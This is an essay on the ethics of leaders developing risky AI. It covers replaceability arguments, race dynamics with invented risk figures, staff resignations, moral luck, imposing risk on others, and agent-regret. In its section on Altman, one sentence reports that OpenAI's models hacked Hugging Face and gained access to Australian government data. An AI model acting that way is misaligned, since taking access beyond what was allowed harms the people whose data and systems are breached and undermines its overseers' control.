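The British philosopher Jonathan Glover defended much of what Williams attacked. His 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (Polish translation, Glover, 2003) opens with a scientist who agrees that his country would do better not to research chemical weapons, but correctly says that someone else will do the work if he does not. Glover points out that a hired killer or a torturer could make the same argument, since somebody will always take the job. He then tries to find what is wrong with the argument, judging acts only by their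 consequences.

Glover first distinguishes making no difference from making a very small one. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and no villager could notice the loss of one. Each bandit therefore believes he has harmed nobody, although the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person who contributes is responsible for a share of it, however small. This principle, which he calls the principle of divisibility, rules out the excuse that one engineer's work is only a thousandth of a dangerous project.

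Holding each person responsible for a thousandth of the harm does not answer the claim that someone else would do the same thousandth. Glover thinks the question "What if everyone did that?" does not answer it either. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he argues that a fair description of the scientist's act must include that an equally able person would replace him. If every scientist in exactly that position took the job, the result would be no worse than if this one did. Thompson's objection faces a similar reply, that an argument many people could use may still be sound for each of them.

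Glover finds a better answer in the side effects of taking or refusing the job. A scientist who refuses is free to do something useful instead, while the person who replaces him might not have done anything useful otherwise. Taking the job makes the field more respectable among colleagues who trust his judgement, and refusing on principle makes it slightly less so. Refusing also lets him campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job to slow the work down from inside, he will have to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

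Glover uses the term "spirals" for side effects that build on themselves. When people sell a currency, confidence falls and more people sell. One scientist's refusal may likewise make the next refusal easier, though nobody can say in advance how many refusals it would take to start a spiral.

Glover accepts that the defence sometimes succeeds. He imagines a scientist with little influence, a large family, and almost no chance of finding another job. If the side effects are too small to matter, Glover thinks we should accept the excuse. He rejects the principle he takes from the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks refusing to take part in a wrong can be self-indulgent when other people suffer as a result. The scientist is very like George, so Glover's reasoning would allow George to take a job that Williams thinks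 he should refuse.

A technology leader is in almost the opposite position to George. She has influence, money and other options, and her example can start a spiral in either direction. Glover says that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell might matter a great deal. One can therefore agree with Glover against Williams about George and still think that the no-difference defence rarely works for a chief executive.

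Fairness may be another objection. Glover thinks that someone who leaves others to do a shared task acts unfairly only if he makes it harder for them. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of teaching notes on the essay, observes that people who care about fairness think it matters even when nobody bears an extra burden. On that view, a company that relies on its rivals' restraint while showing none itself acts wrongly even if the outcome would have been the same anyway.

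### When joining a race makes it safer

The safer-hands defence depends on probabilities that nobody knows. An example with invented figures shows which ones matter. Suppose several companies are racing to build superintelligence, and the winner may lose control of it and cause a catastrophe. If a careful company stays out, a rival wins and the risk is 11%. If the careful company joins, it has a 20% chance of winning, and its system would carry a risk of only 6%. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 11% = 10%, one percentage point lower. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, joining saves 80 million lives on average.

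This assumes the rivals carry on as before. But a new competitor may frighten them into testing less. Suppose the risk from a rival's system rises to 13.5%. The overall risk is then 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 13.5% = 12%, and the careful company has made the world more dangerous by joining.

| Invented figures | Careful company stays out | It joins and rivals carry on as before | It joins and rivals hurry |
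|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it wins the race | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it wins | n/a | 6% | 6% |
| Risk if a rival wins | 11% | 11% | 13.5% |
| Overall risk | 11% | 10% | 12% |

The benefit disappears once the risk from a rival's system rises above 12.25%, an increase of 1.25 points. If competition also weakens the careful company's own standards and raises its risk from 6% to 8%, an increase of 0.75 points in the rivals' risk is enough to cancel the benefit. These changes are small compared with the uncertainty about such risks.

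Even in the favourable case, the careful company creates some of the risk. Of the 10%, 1.2 points come from the system it might build, while its rivals' share falls from 11 points to 8.8. Someone who cares only about consequences will look at the total, but someone who agrees with Williams will also want the company's leader to justify the 1.2 points as something she would be doing to people.

To use the defence honestly, then, a leader would have to know several things:

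- How soon a replacement would arrive, because even a year's delay might give regulators and safety researchers time to prepare.
- How much more careful her company is than the replacement, and whether it will stay that way under pressure.
- How far her entry makes rivals hurry.
- What else she could do with the same people and money. If she could found a testing organisation that cut the rivals' risk to 9.5%, joining the race at 10% would be the worse choice.

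Nobody can observe what would have happened without a leader's company. According to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start it, and the company has long presented itself as the more safety-minded of the two. That is a real attempt to be the safer developer, but we cannot know whether the race would have been slower without Anthropic. It is also uncertain whether a company will stay careful. The Straits Times' *They're playing with our lives* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it fails to control their risks.

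The defence is also tempting to every competitor. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to found modern AI, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally. At most one of these claims can be true. Bengio admits that he spent years minimising his colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. A leader who knows that this happens should publish her estimates of whether her company raises or lowers the risk, let outsiders test them, and say in advance what finding would make her stop. If she still cannot tell, the safer-hands defence does not justify continuing, because the burden of proof is hers.

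### Staying or leaving

Employees face a similar problem. Those who think their organisation is going wrong can leave, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project at Los Alamos, or stay and argue. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice. Umoh notes in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (2026) that staying offers access and influence, while leaving brings the freedom to speak publicly. A manager has more reason to listen to a critic who might leave, but once the critics have left, there is nobody inside to argue.

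Williams discusses resignation briefly in *Politics and Moral Character*, an essay mainly about dirty hands, the situation of a leader who must do wrong to do what is best overall. He writes that the argument for "working from within" has "kept many queasy people tied to many appalling ventures for remarkably long periods". But he does not think that people should resign simply to express disapproval. Anyone deciding whether to resign has to consider the effects. Some of those effects depend on other people believing that the person did not resign merely to produce them. For example, a minister who resigns to embarrass the government will embarrass it less if everyone knows that was her reason.

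Williams adds that resigning changes the rest of a politician's life, so even a sincere politician has to think about her future in politics when deciding whether to stay. Outsiders therefore find it hard to tell whether a politician who stays is protecting a worthwhile project or her career. The same is true of an AI executive, who keeps both her influence and her income by staying.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure it operates under, rather than fake,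 and said that his colleagues saw the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would otherwise move faster. In an interview with *Time* that Bengio quotes, Coxon described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people try to make their own work as safe as they can, even if they think the race may spiral out of control.

Fortune reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. A simple replaceability calculation omits these effects and implies that his exit achieved almost nothing, because Anthropic can hire someone else to do his research. Williams's account helps to explain the public response. Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful, but it is harder to suspect this of a man who gives up his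 job over the danger. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered Fortune's requests for comment, though Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, spoke out instead, writing publicly the next day that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Stanciuc sees a trap here rather than hypocrisy, since everyone involved seems to believe in the danger and nobody believes that they can stop alone. Hubinger's candour has value that an outsider's could not have, because he knows the state of the work. It also makes his position harder to defend, because without a plan he needs a reason beyond good intentions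 to think that his presence improves the odds.

Joe Benton, who had worked under Hubinger, combined exit and voice. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will replace them, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton left for METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks. This is the alternative that Glover thought people forget when they say that someone else would do the job. Benton had already left when Coxon resigned, but he writes that Coxon's decision made him want to speak sooner. This is weak evidence of a spiral in speaking out, though not yet in leaving.

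David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had left by early October. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked as AI became more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In that reply, OpenAI did not address his complaint that it sprints from one launch to the next.

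On 8 October Bengio asked everyone at the leading companies who truly prioritises safety to leave. He granted that there are good reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes gave way to making the next model easier to ship. If the most careful people follow his advice, the least careful may build the technology. His appeal is therefore sound only if the careful people do little good where they are or could do more elsewhere, and he believes both. He runs LawZero, a non-profit trying to design safe AI, and says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He is also recruiting, so his readers have some reason to check his estimate of how much good they would do at LawZero. Nobody has measured how much safety staff lower the risk from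 inside the companies, and the effect probably depends on whether they can delay a launch or only write a memo about it.

### Offering to slow down together

A chief executive who resigns hands her power to a successor. If she stays, she can slow the company down, an option Coxon lacked. In September 2026 Amodei argued that AI companies should slow the advance of their most powerful models so that safety work could catch up, and Altman backed the idea. Umoh points out that Amodei's proposed limits depend on coordination across the industry, not on Anthropic acting alone. Altman suggested that leading companies were discussing collective action, but Benton warns that companies that agreed among themselves to hold back would currently risk antitrust liability.

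In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio complained that companies admit the risks but "say they are locked in a race". Two weeks later, he wrote that the chief executives did not act like people who truly believed they had a choice.

Whether a company does enough by offering to slow down if its rivals do depends partly on what would happen if it slowed down alone. If two drivers are racing through a town and each offers to brake if the other does, a pedestrian can fairly tell both to brake now, because she is safer even if only one of them does. An AI company can reply that slowing down alone may only let a less careful company take the lead.

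Whether that reply works depends on how the rivals respond, as the invented figures show. When the rivals hurry, the overall risk is 12%. Suppose the careful company now slows down alone, which halves its chance of winning to 10% but cuts the risk from its own system to 3%. If the rivals keep hurrying, the overall risk rises to 12.45%. If they relax a little, so that the risk from a rival's system falls from 13.5% to 12%, the overall risk drops to 11.1%. A leader who says slowing down alone would be useless is therefore making a prediction about her rivals, and she should say what it is based on.

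Many precautions do not depend on rivals. Without waiting for a treaty, a company can let outsiders test its models, report accidents and near misses, and disclose how fast its systems are improving, as Benton asks. It can also decline to release a model that it knows to be unsafe. Constantin reports that OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. That decision and the six-week delay that Amodei announced in November suggest that competition leaves leaders more room for caution than they sometimes claim. A conditional offer does not excuse leaders from taking such steps.

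A long slowdown is different, because one company might take all the losses while the danger stayed the same or grew. A leader may reasonably agree to slow down only if others do too. For that offer to mean much, she has to state the terms she would accept, let others verify that she is complying, and support laws that would bind her company along with the rest. If her rivals refuse, she has acted in good faith, but their refusal does not justify continuing. She still has to show that the world is safer with her company developing the technology.

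## Blame for dangerous gambles that turn out well

A leader who goes ahead with a dangerous technology may never harm anyone. Suppose two executives at different companies approve identical releases of an AI system. Both have read the same test results and know that the release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, which makes 100 expected deaths. One release goes smoothly, while the other kills 100,000 people. Nothing that either executive knew, wanted or did explains the difference.

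Most people would blame the unlucky executive far more. They might want her in prison, while the lucky executive receives a bonus. It is also unclear whether the lucky executive wronged the people she endangered, since none of them was harmed.

### Nagel's problem of moral luck

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979), in *Moral Luck*, begins with the idea, which almost everyone accepts, that we cannot fairly judge people for what they do not control. Philosophers call this the control principle. It implies that the two executives deserve the same blame, because they differ only in something neither controlled.

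Yet we constantly judge people by results. In one of Nagel's examples, someone has carelessly left a baby in a bath with the water running. As she runs upstairs, she already knows that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned, and that otherwise she has merely been careless. Nagel describes four kinds of luck that affect moral judgement in this way:

- **Luck in results.** This is what separates the two executives.
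- **Luck in circumstances.** A manager at a furniture company might have approved the same release, but nobody ever asks her to.
- **Luck in character.** Some people are reckless or vain by temperament, and they did not choose to be.
- **Luck in causes.** Earlier events that a person did not control shape even her choices.

Nagel thinks it would be too easy to give up the control principle on the grounds that our own judgements contradict it. When we notice that someone lacked control in a new kind of case, we come to doubt that blaming her is fair, rather than merely applying a rule. But if we subtract everything that luck contributed, the part of a person that we can judge shrinks to "an extensionless point". Nagel believes the problem has, in a sense, no solution.

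Nagel's political examples are closest to the position of technology leaders. In 1825 a group of Russian officers, the Decembrists, persuaded their troops to revolt against Tsar Nicholas I. If they had established a constitutional government, they would be heroes. They failed, and Nagel holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishments their troops suffered. He thinks the leaders of the American Revolution would also have had to blame themselves if it had ended in bloodshed and harsher rule. In his view, a leader who decides well on the evidence can still deserve reproach, because the outcome partly determines what she has done.

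But Nagel does not think a good outcome excuses everything. At Munich in 1938, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, agreed to let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. If Hitler had died of a heart attack soon afterwards, Nagel writes, Chamberlain would still have betrayed the Czechs, though few people would now remember it as a great moral disaster. He also writes that some acts are "so risky, that no results can make them all right". He does not say how risky an act must be, but the lucky executive's release could qualify.

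### Are the two executives equally to blame?

Many philosophers think two executives who take the same dangerous gamble are equally to blame, even if only one gamble ends in disaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* describes a version of this view from Norvin Richards and Michael Zimmerman, who separate how much someone is to blame from what she is to blame for. On their view, the unlucky executive is responsible for 100,000 deaths and the lucky one for none, but they can be blameworthy to the same degree. Rosebury (1995), in *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, also denies that outcomes change what anyone deserves. He argues that inquiring into the facts is an inseparable part of moral responsibility, and that recognising this lets us explain apparent cases of moral luck without accepting that moral luck exists.

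Anyone who takes this position has to explain why the executives seem so different. Part of the explanation is that the public rarely knows how risky a decision was, so people infer the risk from the outcome. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 90% chance that a company was careful and ran a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, and a 10% chance that it cut corners and ran a 1 in 10 risk. After a disaster, she should be about 92% sure that it cut corners. After an uneventful release, that probability should fall only to about 9%. A disaster is therefore much stronger evidence of recklessness than one success is of care. But we already know that the two executives took equal risks, so the disaster is no evidence that the unlucky one was more reckless.

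Anger probably explains the rest. Thousands of bereaved families are furious with the unlucky executive, while hardly anyone has heard of the lucky one's decision. Adam Smith noticed in the eighteenth century that people agree in the abstract that luck should not affect blame, but let it affect their feelings in almost every particular case.

If the lucky and unlucky executives are equally to blame, then either the lucky one deserves the condemnation we reserve for people who cause mass deaths, or the unlucky one deserves only what we would say to someone whose gamble succeeded. Few bereaved families would accept the second conclusion. And if luck in results cannot affect blame, then luck in circumstances presumably cannot either, so the furniture manager who would have approved the release is as blameworthy as the executives who did. Zimmerman is willing to accept conclusions of this kind,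 but most people are not.

*In Defense of Moral Luck* argues that a reckless driver who kills someone is more blameworthy than an equally reckless driver who does not. It also argues that we should give up the control principle, the idea that people are blameworthy only for what they control, where it conflicts with this judgment. On this view, an executive whose gamble ends in disaster is more blameworthy than one who took the same gamble and was lucky, with the drawback that her blame depends partly on chance.

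For most practical purposes, it is enough to distinguish how much leaders are to blame from what they are to blame for. The two executives made the same decision on the same evidence, so a board that knew all the facts should trust them equally, but only the unlucky one has deaths to answer for and families to compensate. A society that blamed leaders only after disasters would overlook about 999 of every 1,000 who took this gamble. It would also face disasters before long, because 1,000 independent releases of this kind carry a 63% chance of at least one.

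### Gauguin and success as a justification

Bernard Williams, who coined the phrase "moral luck", asked whether success can justify a gamble after the event. *Gauguin's lucky escape* (Lang, 2018) examines Williams's main example, a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin. This Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Tahiti, without knowing whether he will be any good. He isn't indifferent to morality, and he knows that his family has a claim on him. Williams thinks Gauguin will have a basis for believing that he was justified if he becomes a great painter, but not if he turns out to have no talent.

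Whether failure proves Gauguin wrong depends on its cause. If his ship sinks on the way to Tahiti, he never finds out whether he could paint, so he lacks a justification but has not been proved wrong. If he arrives, paints for years and produces nothing good, the project has failed because of him, and Williams says this proves him wrong.

Williams was attacking the view, which he found in Kant, that morality is immune to luck and matters more than anything else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* presents the attack as a dilemma. If Gauguin's success justifies him morally, moral value sometimes depends on luck. If it justifies him in some other way, moral value is not always what matters most. Nagel replies that success may determine how Gauguin feels about his life without justifying him to anyone else, in which case those feelings need not be moral. Williams accepts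 that Gauguin's family may go on complaining, however good the paintings are.

The lucky executive has an even weaker case than Gauguin. Gauguin's paintings show that he had the talent he was gambling on, but an uneventful release shows almost nothing about the executive, since a careless one would probably have been lucky too. She would be more like Gauguin if outsiders had put the risk at 1 in 10 and her safety team had correctly judged it far lower because of a new method it had invented. Later tests of the method, unlike the release alone, might then vindicate her judgement.

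In *Partiality and Retrospective Justification*, Salow makes a related distinction between two ways of looking back. In one variation, "Gauguin the Gambler", Gauguin bets his family's savings on a single number at roulette and wins. He is glad he did it, but only because he now knows where the ball landed. When he considers what he knew at the time, he feels sick. The lucky executive's relief is the same kind of gladness, and Salow agrees with the philosopher R. Jay Wallace that such gladness does not make remorse or blame inappropriate.

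Salow defends a different kind of endorsement, in which a person judges her past choice by values she has acquired since, but uses only the information she had at the time. In his example, a couple can adopt either Alfred or Bob. Bob needs them much more, but they choose Alfred for his cute smile. Years later they love Alfred and are glad they chose him. Salow thinks the choice was wrong but that they should not feel remorse for it, and he argues more tentatively that other people should not blame them either.

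Salow's argument relies on special ties to particular people or projects. An executive might claim something similar, since she may come to care deeply about the company she built and the customers who depend on it. But Salow says that other people's rights and well-being mostly have the same claim on everyone. The people she endangered had that claim before the release and still have it. Even in the adoption case, Bob could reasonably say that the couple's love for Alfred is no reason for him to forgive them.

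### When is it wrong to put others at risk?

Gauguin's family lost a husband and father, but the people the lucky executive endangered lost nothing they would notice, and most never knew they had been in danger. If wronging people requires harming them, the executive wronged nobody.

The legal philosopher John Oberdiek disagrees in his book *Imposing Risk* (2017). He argues that putting people at risk takes safe options away from them and so reduces their autonomy, even if they are never hurt. Someone who buries a mine in a public field does this to everyone who walks there, including those who miss it. A sceptic can object that a walker who misses the mine has the same afternoon she would have had anyway. Oberdiek answers that autonomy depends on which options people have as well as on what happens to them. This answer is more convincing for large risks than for tiny ones, which barely change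 anyone's options. He therefore does not forbid all risks, but asks whether the person imposing a risk could justify it to everyone who bears it.

In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. Otherwise nobody could drive a car or light a stove. Hansson allows exposing someone to risk when this is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can be such a system if its rules are fair, because drivers endanger one another but each gains from being allowed to drive.

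Hansson contrasts this with the usual method of risk analysis, which adds up all the benefits and subtracts all the harms, whoever receives them. Suppose the 100,000 people whom the executive's release might kill all live in one town, so each faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, and the system will cure a disease that would otherwise kill 1 in 100 of them. Each resident's risk of death then falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the executive can give every one of them a good reason for the release. Now suppose the disease exists only in another country. If the system saves as many people there, the total gain is the same, but the town's residents face a new danger and get nothing for it.

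Justifying a risk to each person separately also has a weakness. Suppose the release might kill 100,000 people, and everyone in the world is equally likely to be among them. The expected death toll is still 100, but each person's risk is now about 1 in 80 million, and hardly anyone has a serious complaint about a risk that small. If only individual complaints mattered, a company could make a dangerous release more acceptable by spreading the danger over more people. The total expected deaths must therefore count too.

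Benefiting people does not replace getting their consent, but a company cannot ask everyone in the world, and if it needed unanimous agreement, one person could block a vaccine. The nearest substitute is a fair procedure, in which the public learns about the risk and an independent body can refuse permission. Procedures have limits, because a majority can vote to put a minority in danger, and foreigners and future generations have no vote. A leader therefore needs both a fair procedure and a fair distribution of benefits. If an executive had neither and her gamble turned out well, she still wronged the people she exposed to the risk, though much less seriously than if she had killed them.

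### Altman's trade-offs

In October 2026, Politico asked Altman how his views on AI rules differed from Amodei's. He replied that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's "agency", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*. His examples were hacks, scams and other misuse, and he expected people to do "orders of magnitude, more good stuff than bad stuff". But he said people should accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand", not "the really catastrophic risk". According to Sunil (2026) in *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'*, that risk includes a serious loss of control to AI.

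Altman was arguing against concentrating control of AI. He said he understood the view that one laboratory should hold the technology and share the gains, but called this "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). Anthropic responded that its proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models.

For scams and ordinary hacks, Altman has a reasonable case. Most people can use AI, as most people can use roads, and his concern for agency resembles Oberdiek's, since heavy restrictions also take options away. But weighing good stuff against bad stuff is the kind of sum that Hansson criticises. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam gets nothing back from a stranger's productivity, so a fair system would have to protect or compensate her. The argument from agency also does not cover what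 OpenAI's own models did earlier in the year. They hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and gained access to Australian government data, which gave the people affected no more control over their lives.

Altman's limit is harder to apply than it sounds. The two executives understand their risk exactly, and the number of possible deaths is capped, but 100,000 deaths would still be a catastrophe. Like Jonas's rule, a ban on catastrophic risk forbids too much unless it includes a threshold for how likely a catastrophe may be. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, reports Altman's view that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. Taken literally, this would rule out even a one in a billion chance of extinction.

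In that September interview, Altman called a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable", but said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*). Only days earlier, Hubinger had put the risk within a decade above 10%. According to Sunil, Altman also insisted that OpenAI had not taken such a risk and never would. These statements are hard to reconcile. If nobody can estimate the chance of extinction, it is not one of the "risks that we understand", and OpenAI needs another reason to say it has stayed within the limit. It might point to tests showing that its current models are too weak to cause an extinction. That would be a good answer for those models, but OpenAI would have to make the case again for each stronger one.

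Altman's remark also leaves open who accepts the risk on the world's behalf. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, objected to letting "a handful of tech oligarchs" decide for everyone else, and the state has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. OpenAI has involved outsiders to some extent. It backed a California law that requires companies to publish safety plans and report any loss of control, and asked the state to add monitoring of models during development. Its president, Greg Brockman, also signed a White House agreement on voluntary standards. Reporting duties and voluntary standards give the public more information about the danger, but they do not let anyone outside the company block a release. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has proposed a regulator with that power, modelled on the one for American aviation. This would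 be closer to a fair procedure, although people in other countries would bear the same risk and have no say in the regulator's decisions.

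## Regret, agent-regret, guilt, shame and remorse

An executive who says she regrets what her company did might only be sorry that it happened, or she might believe that she wronged someone. We can distinguish the feelings that people call "regret" by asking what each is about, whether it implies fault, who can feel it, and what it moves a person to do.

| Feeling | What it is about | Does it imply fault? | Who can feel it | What it moves a person to do |
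|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | Something that could have been better | No | Anyone who knows of it | Wish it were otherwise, and perhaps help |
| Agent-regret | A harm one caused oneself | No | Only someone who helped to cause it | Make amends in person |
| Guilt | Oneself as a wrongdoer, and what one deserves | Yes | Someone who did wrong | Confess, accept blame or punishment |
| Remorse | The wrong, and the person one wronged | Yes | Someone who did wrong | Apologise and repair the harm |
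| Shame | The kind of person one is, or the group one belongs to | Not always | Anyone who falls short of a standard they care about, or whose group does | Hide, or try to become better |

Regret is the broadest of the five. Sussman points out in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* that a person can regret that the summer was hot, that nobody can square the circle, or that his children cannot grow up and remain his sweet little babies. Some philosophers use the word more narrowly. Daniel Jacobson holds that regret always concerns one's own errors, and would say that a spectator feels dismay. The broader use is closer to ordinary speech.

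Sussman distinguishes remorse from guilt, although the two overlap so much that many people treat them as one feeling. Someone who feels remorse thinks about the wrongful act, while someone who feels guilty thinks about herself and what she deserves for it. That is why we criticise people for wallowing in guilt but not in remorse. An executive who tells every interviewer that she will never forgive herself may feel real guilt, but the bereaved families might prefer to hear from her directly.

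Remorse also involves accepting a duty to make amends. A bystander can agree that the executive ought to apologise, but he cannot feel remorse on her behalf, because he has nothing to apologise for. Shame need not lead to amends, since a man ashamed of his part in an accident may want above all to keep it secret.

### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams introduced the term "agent-regret" in his essay "Moral Luck", which the website Information Philosopher reproduces. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We can suppose he was sober and attentive, he had maintained his brakes, and the child ran out too late for anyone to stop.

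Everyone who sees the accident will be horrified, but Williams thinks the driver will feel something no spectator feels, even one sitting next to him in the cab. The passenger can come close only if he starts to think he could have prevented the accident, perhaps by shouting. The driver knows that he killed the child, and he deeply wishes he had done something differently, although he had no reason to at the time.

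The driver's friends will tell him that the death was not his fault, and they are right to do so. They are trying to help him see it as a spectator would, with sadness but no special connection to it. Williams argues that he should need this persuasion, and that we would have doubts about a driver who took that view "too blandly or readily" on his own. If he climbed down from the cab, said he was under the speed limit and asked how soon he could finish his deliveries, we would think less of him, even though he was telling the truth about his speed.

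Williams uses insurance to test for agent-regret. Suppose somebody else has already paid the premiums and the insurer compensates the family. If this news settles the driver's unease, he was treating the death as an expense that someone had to cover. If he feels agent-regret, he will still be uneasy and want to do something himself, such as write to the parents, even though he knows that nothing he does can make up for their loss. Sometimes he can do nothing, and only the wish to repair the harm remains.

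Jake Wojtowicz gives an everyday example of the contrast in *Bernard Williams on regarding one's own action purely externally*. Maddie smashes Zack's vase by accident. She could say "I'm so sorry I smashed it", or she could say it's a shame that his vase was smashed, as any other friend of his might. In the second case she knows she did it, and may even offer to pay, but it doesn't matter to her that she was the one who did it. This detachment is not always a fault. Wojtowicz also imagines a grandfather who killed a tree as a boy by carving into it, and who now regrets this exactly as he would if any other child had done it, and few people would hold that against him.

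Williams complained that philosophers had allowed for only two feelings here, the regret of a spectator and remorse for something one did voluntarily, and the driver's feeling is neither. Remorse would fit if he had been drunk or had neglected his brakes, even if he meant no harm, since people can feel remorse for carelessness as well as for malice.

### Is agent-regret rational?

Sussman asks how the driver's feeling can be rational when the driver believes the same things as the bystanders. They all know he is blameless, yet he wants to apologise. If he asks the parents to forgive him, we will tell him there is nothing to forgive. But if he had already worked that out for himself, we would think something was badly wrong with him. So it seems that a good person in his position must be confused.

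One explanation is that the driver feels a cautious kind of remorse. People judge themselves kindly, so a decent driver will suspect that he was at fault until someone less biased has cleared him. It is also worse to withhold an apology he owes, which would be an injustice, than to offer one he does not owe, which is usually a kindness. Sussman sets out this explanation, and Brian Rosebury has defended a version of it. It is probably true of many leaders, since an executive whose product has killed people can seldom be certain that she did everything she should have.

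Suspecting oneself of fault does not explain every case of agent-regret. In *Agent-Regret and the Social Practice of Moral Luck*, MacKenzie (2017) imagines a cook who serves a guest clam chowder. It sets off an allergy that neither of them knew about, and the guest spends a week in hospital. The cook has no reason to suspect herself of any fault, but it would be odd if she felt no worse about it than the neighbours did.

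Sussman's own answer begins with self-defence. The lorry threatens the child's life, although its driver is innocent. Another motorist may ram the lorry to stop it, and if the child happened to be carrying a rocket launcher, she might be entitled to fire it. On this view, bad luck has made enemies of people who have not wronged each other. When the danger is over, they need a way to acknowledge that they are no longer enemies. No ritual exists for this, so they use the one for wrongdoing. The driver asks for forgiveness, and the parents, if they can, tell him that he does not need it.

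Sussman's answer explains why nobody feels a matching pride in benefits they cause by luck. If you stop a child to ask the way and so keep her from walking under a lorry, you will be glad, but you haven't made an enemy and have nothing to repair. It works less well when there is nobody to make peace with. If the driver had killed a hermit with no family or friends, we would still be troubled to see him drive on and give it no more thought.

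Julie Tannenbaum bases her answer on the driver's values. Someone can meet all his obligations and still fail to live up to what he values. The driver values children's lives, and he has killed a child. Tannenbaum compares him to a tennis player who loses a match because of the weather and can regret losing although she did nothing wrong. MacKenzie replies that we rather admire a player who shrugs off such a loss, but not a driver who shrugs off a death. She adds that if a driver had killed her child, she would want him to apologise because he felt he owed an apology, not because the death had called his values into question.

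MacKenzie thinks philosophers have been asking the wrong question about agent-regret, which she compares to embarrassment. A man whose airline has lost his luggage arrives at his best friend's formal wedding in jeans and a ripped T-shirt. He is embarrassed and apologises. The couple tell him not to be silly, though they would have been a little hurt if he had not apologised. Nobody is confused about whose fault it was. They are following rules of etiquette, and it makes no sense to ask whether embarrassment is rational apart from such rules.

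In the same way, MacKenzie argues, agent-regret belongs to an unwritten social practice for coping with terrible accidents. The practice gives the driver the role of the "bad guy", so that the parents have someone to be angry with and, perhaps, to forgive. By accepting the role, he shows that he is not someone who takes a death lightly. On this view, we can ask whether his feelings follow the practice and whether the practice as a whole does people good, but not whether a theory of blame justifies agent-regret apart from the practice.

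But a practice that is useful to most people can still be cruel to some. An innocent driver who has to play the villain may suffer for years, and *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that we should find ways to respond to such people without blaming them. MacKenzie accepts that the practice could be unjustified. She also gives the driver a rather weak reason to apologise, which is that people in his position do.

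Wolf (2001), in *The Moral of Moral Luck*, describes two drivers who have both put off a brake inspection and so run a slightly higher risk of an accident. One kills a child. He has nightmares, cannot drive for weeks and feels that he must do something for the family. The other reads about the accident in the newspaper and immediately books a brake repair, but he has no nightmares and drives that same day without difficulty. Wolf thinks the two deserve equal blame, and that an impartial observer should say so. Yet each seems to feel roughly what he should, and we would be appalled if their reactions were swapped.

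Wolf explains this by an unnamed virtue, that of taking responsibility for one's actions and their consequences beyond what strict fairness demands. Someone with this virtue offers to pay for a vase she broke even if it is unclear whether she was careless. She may also take the blame for harm done by an agency she runs. Wolf sees this partly as a form of generosity. It also shows that a person accepts that she lives among other people and affects them in ways she cannot fully control. The detached driver treats everything beyond his own intentions as someone else's business. Wolf thinks that people can have too much of this virtue, as they can of others.

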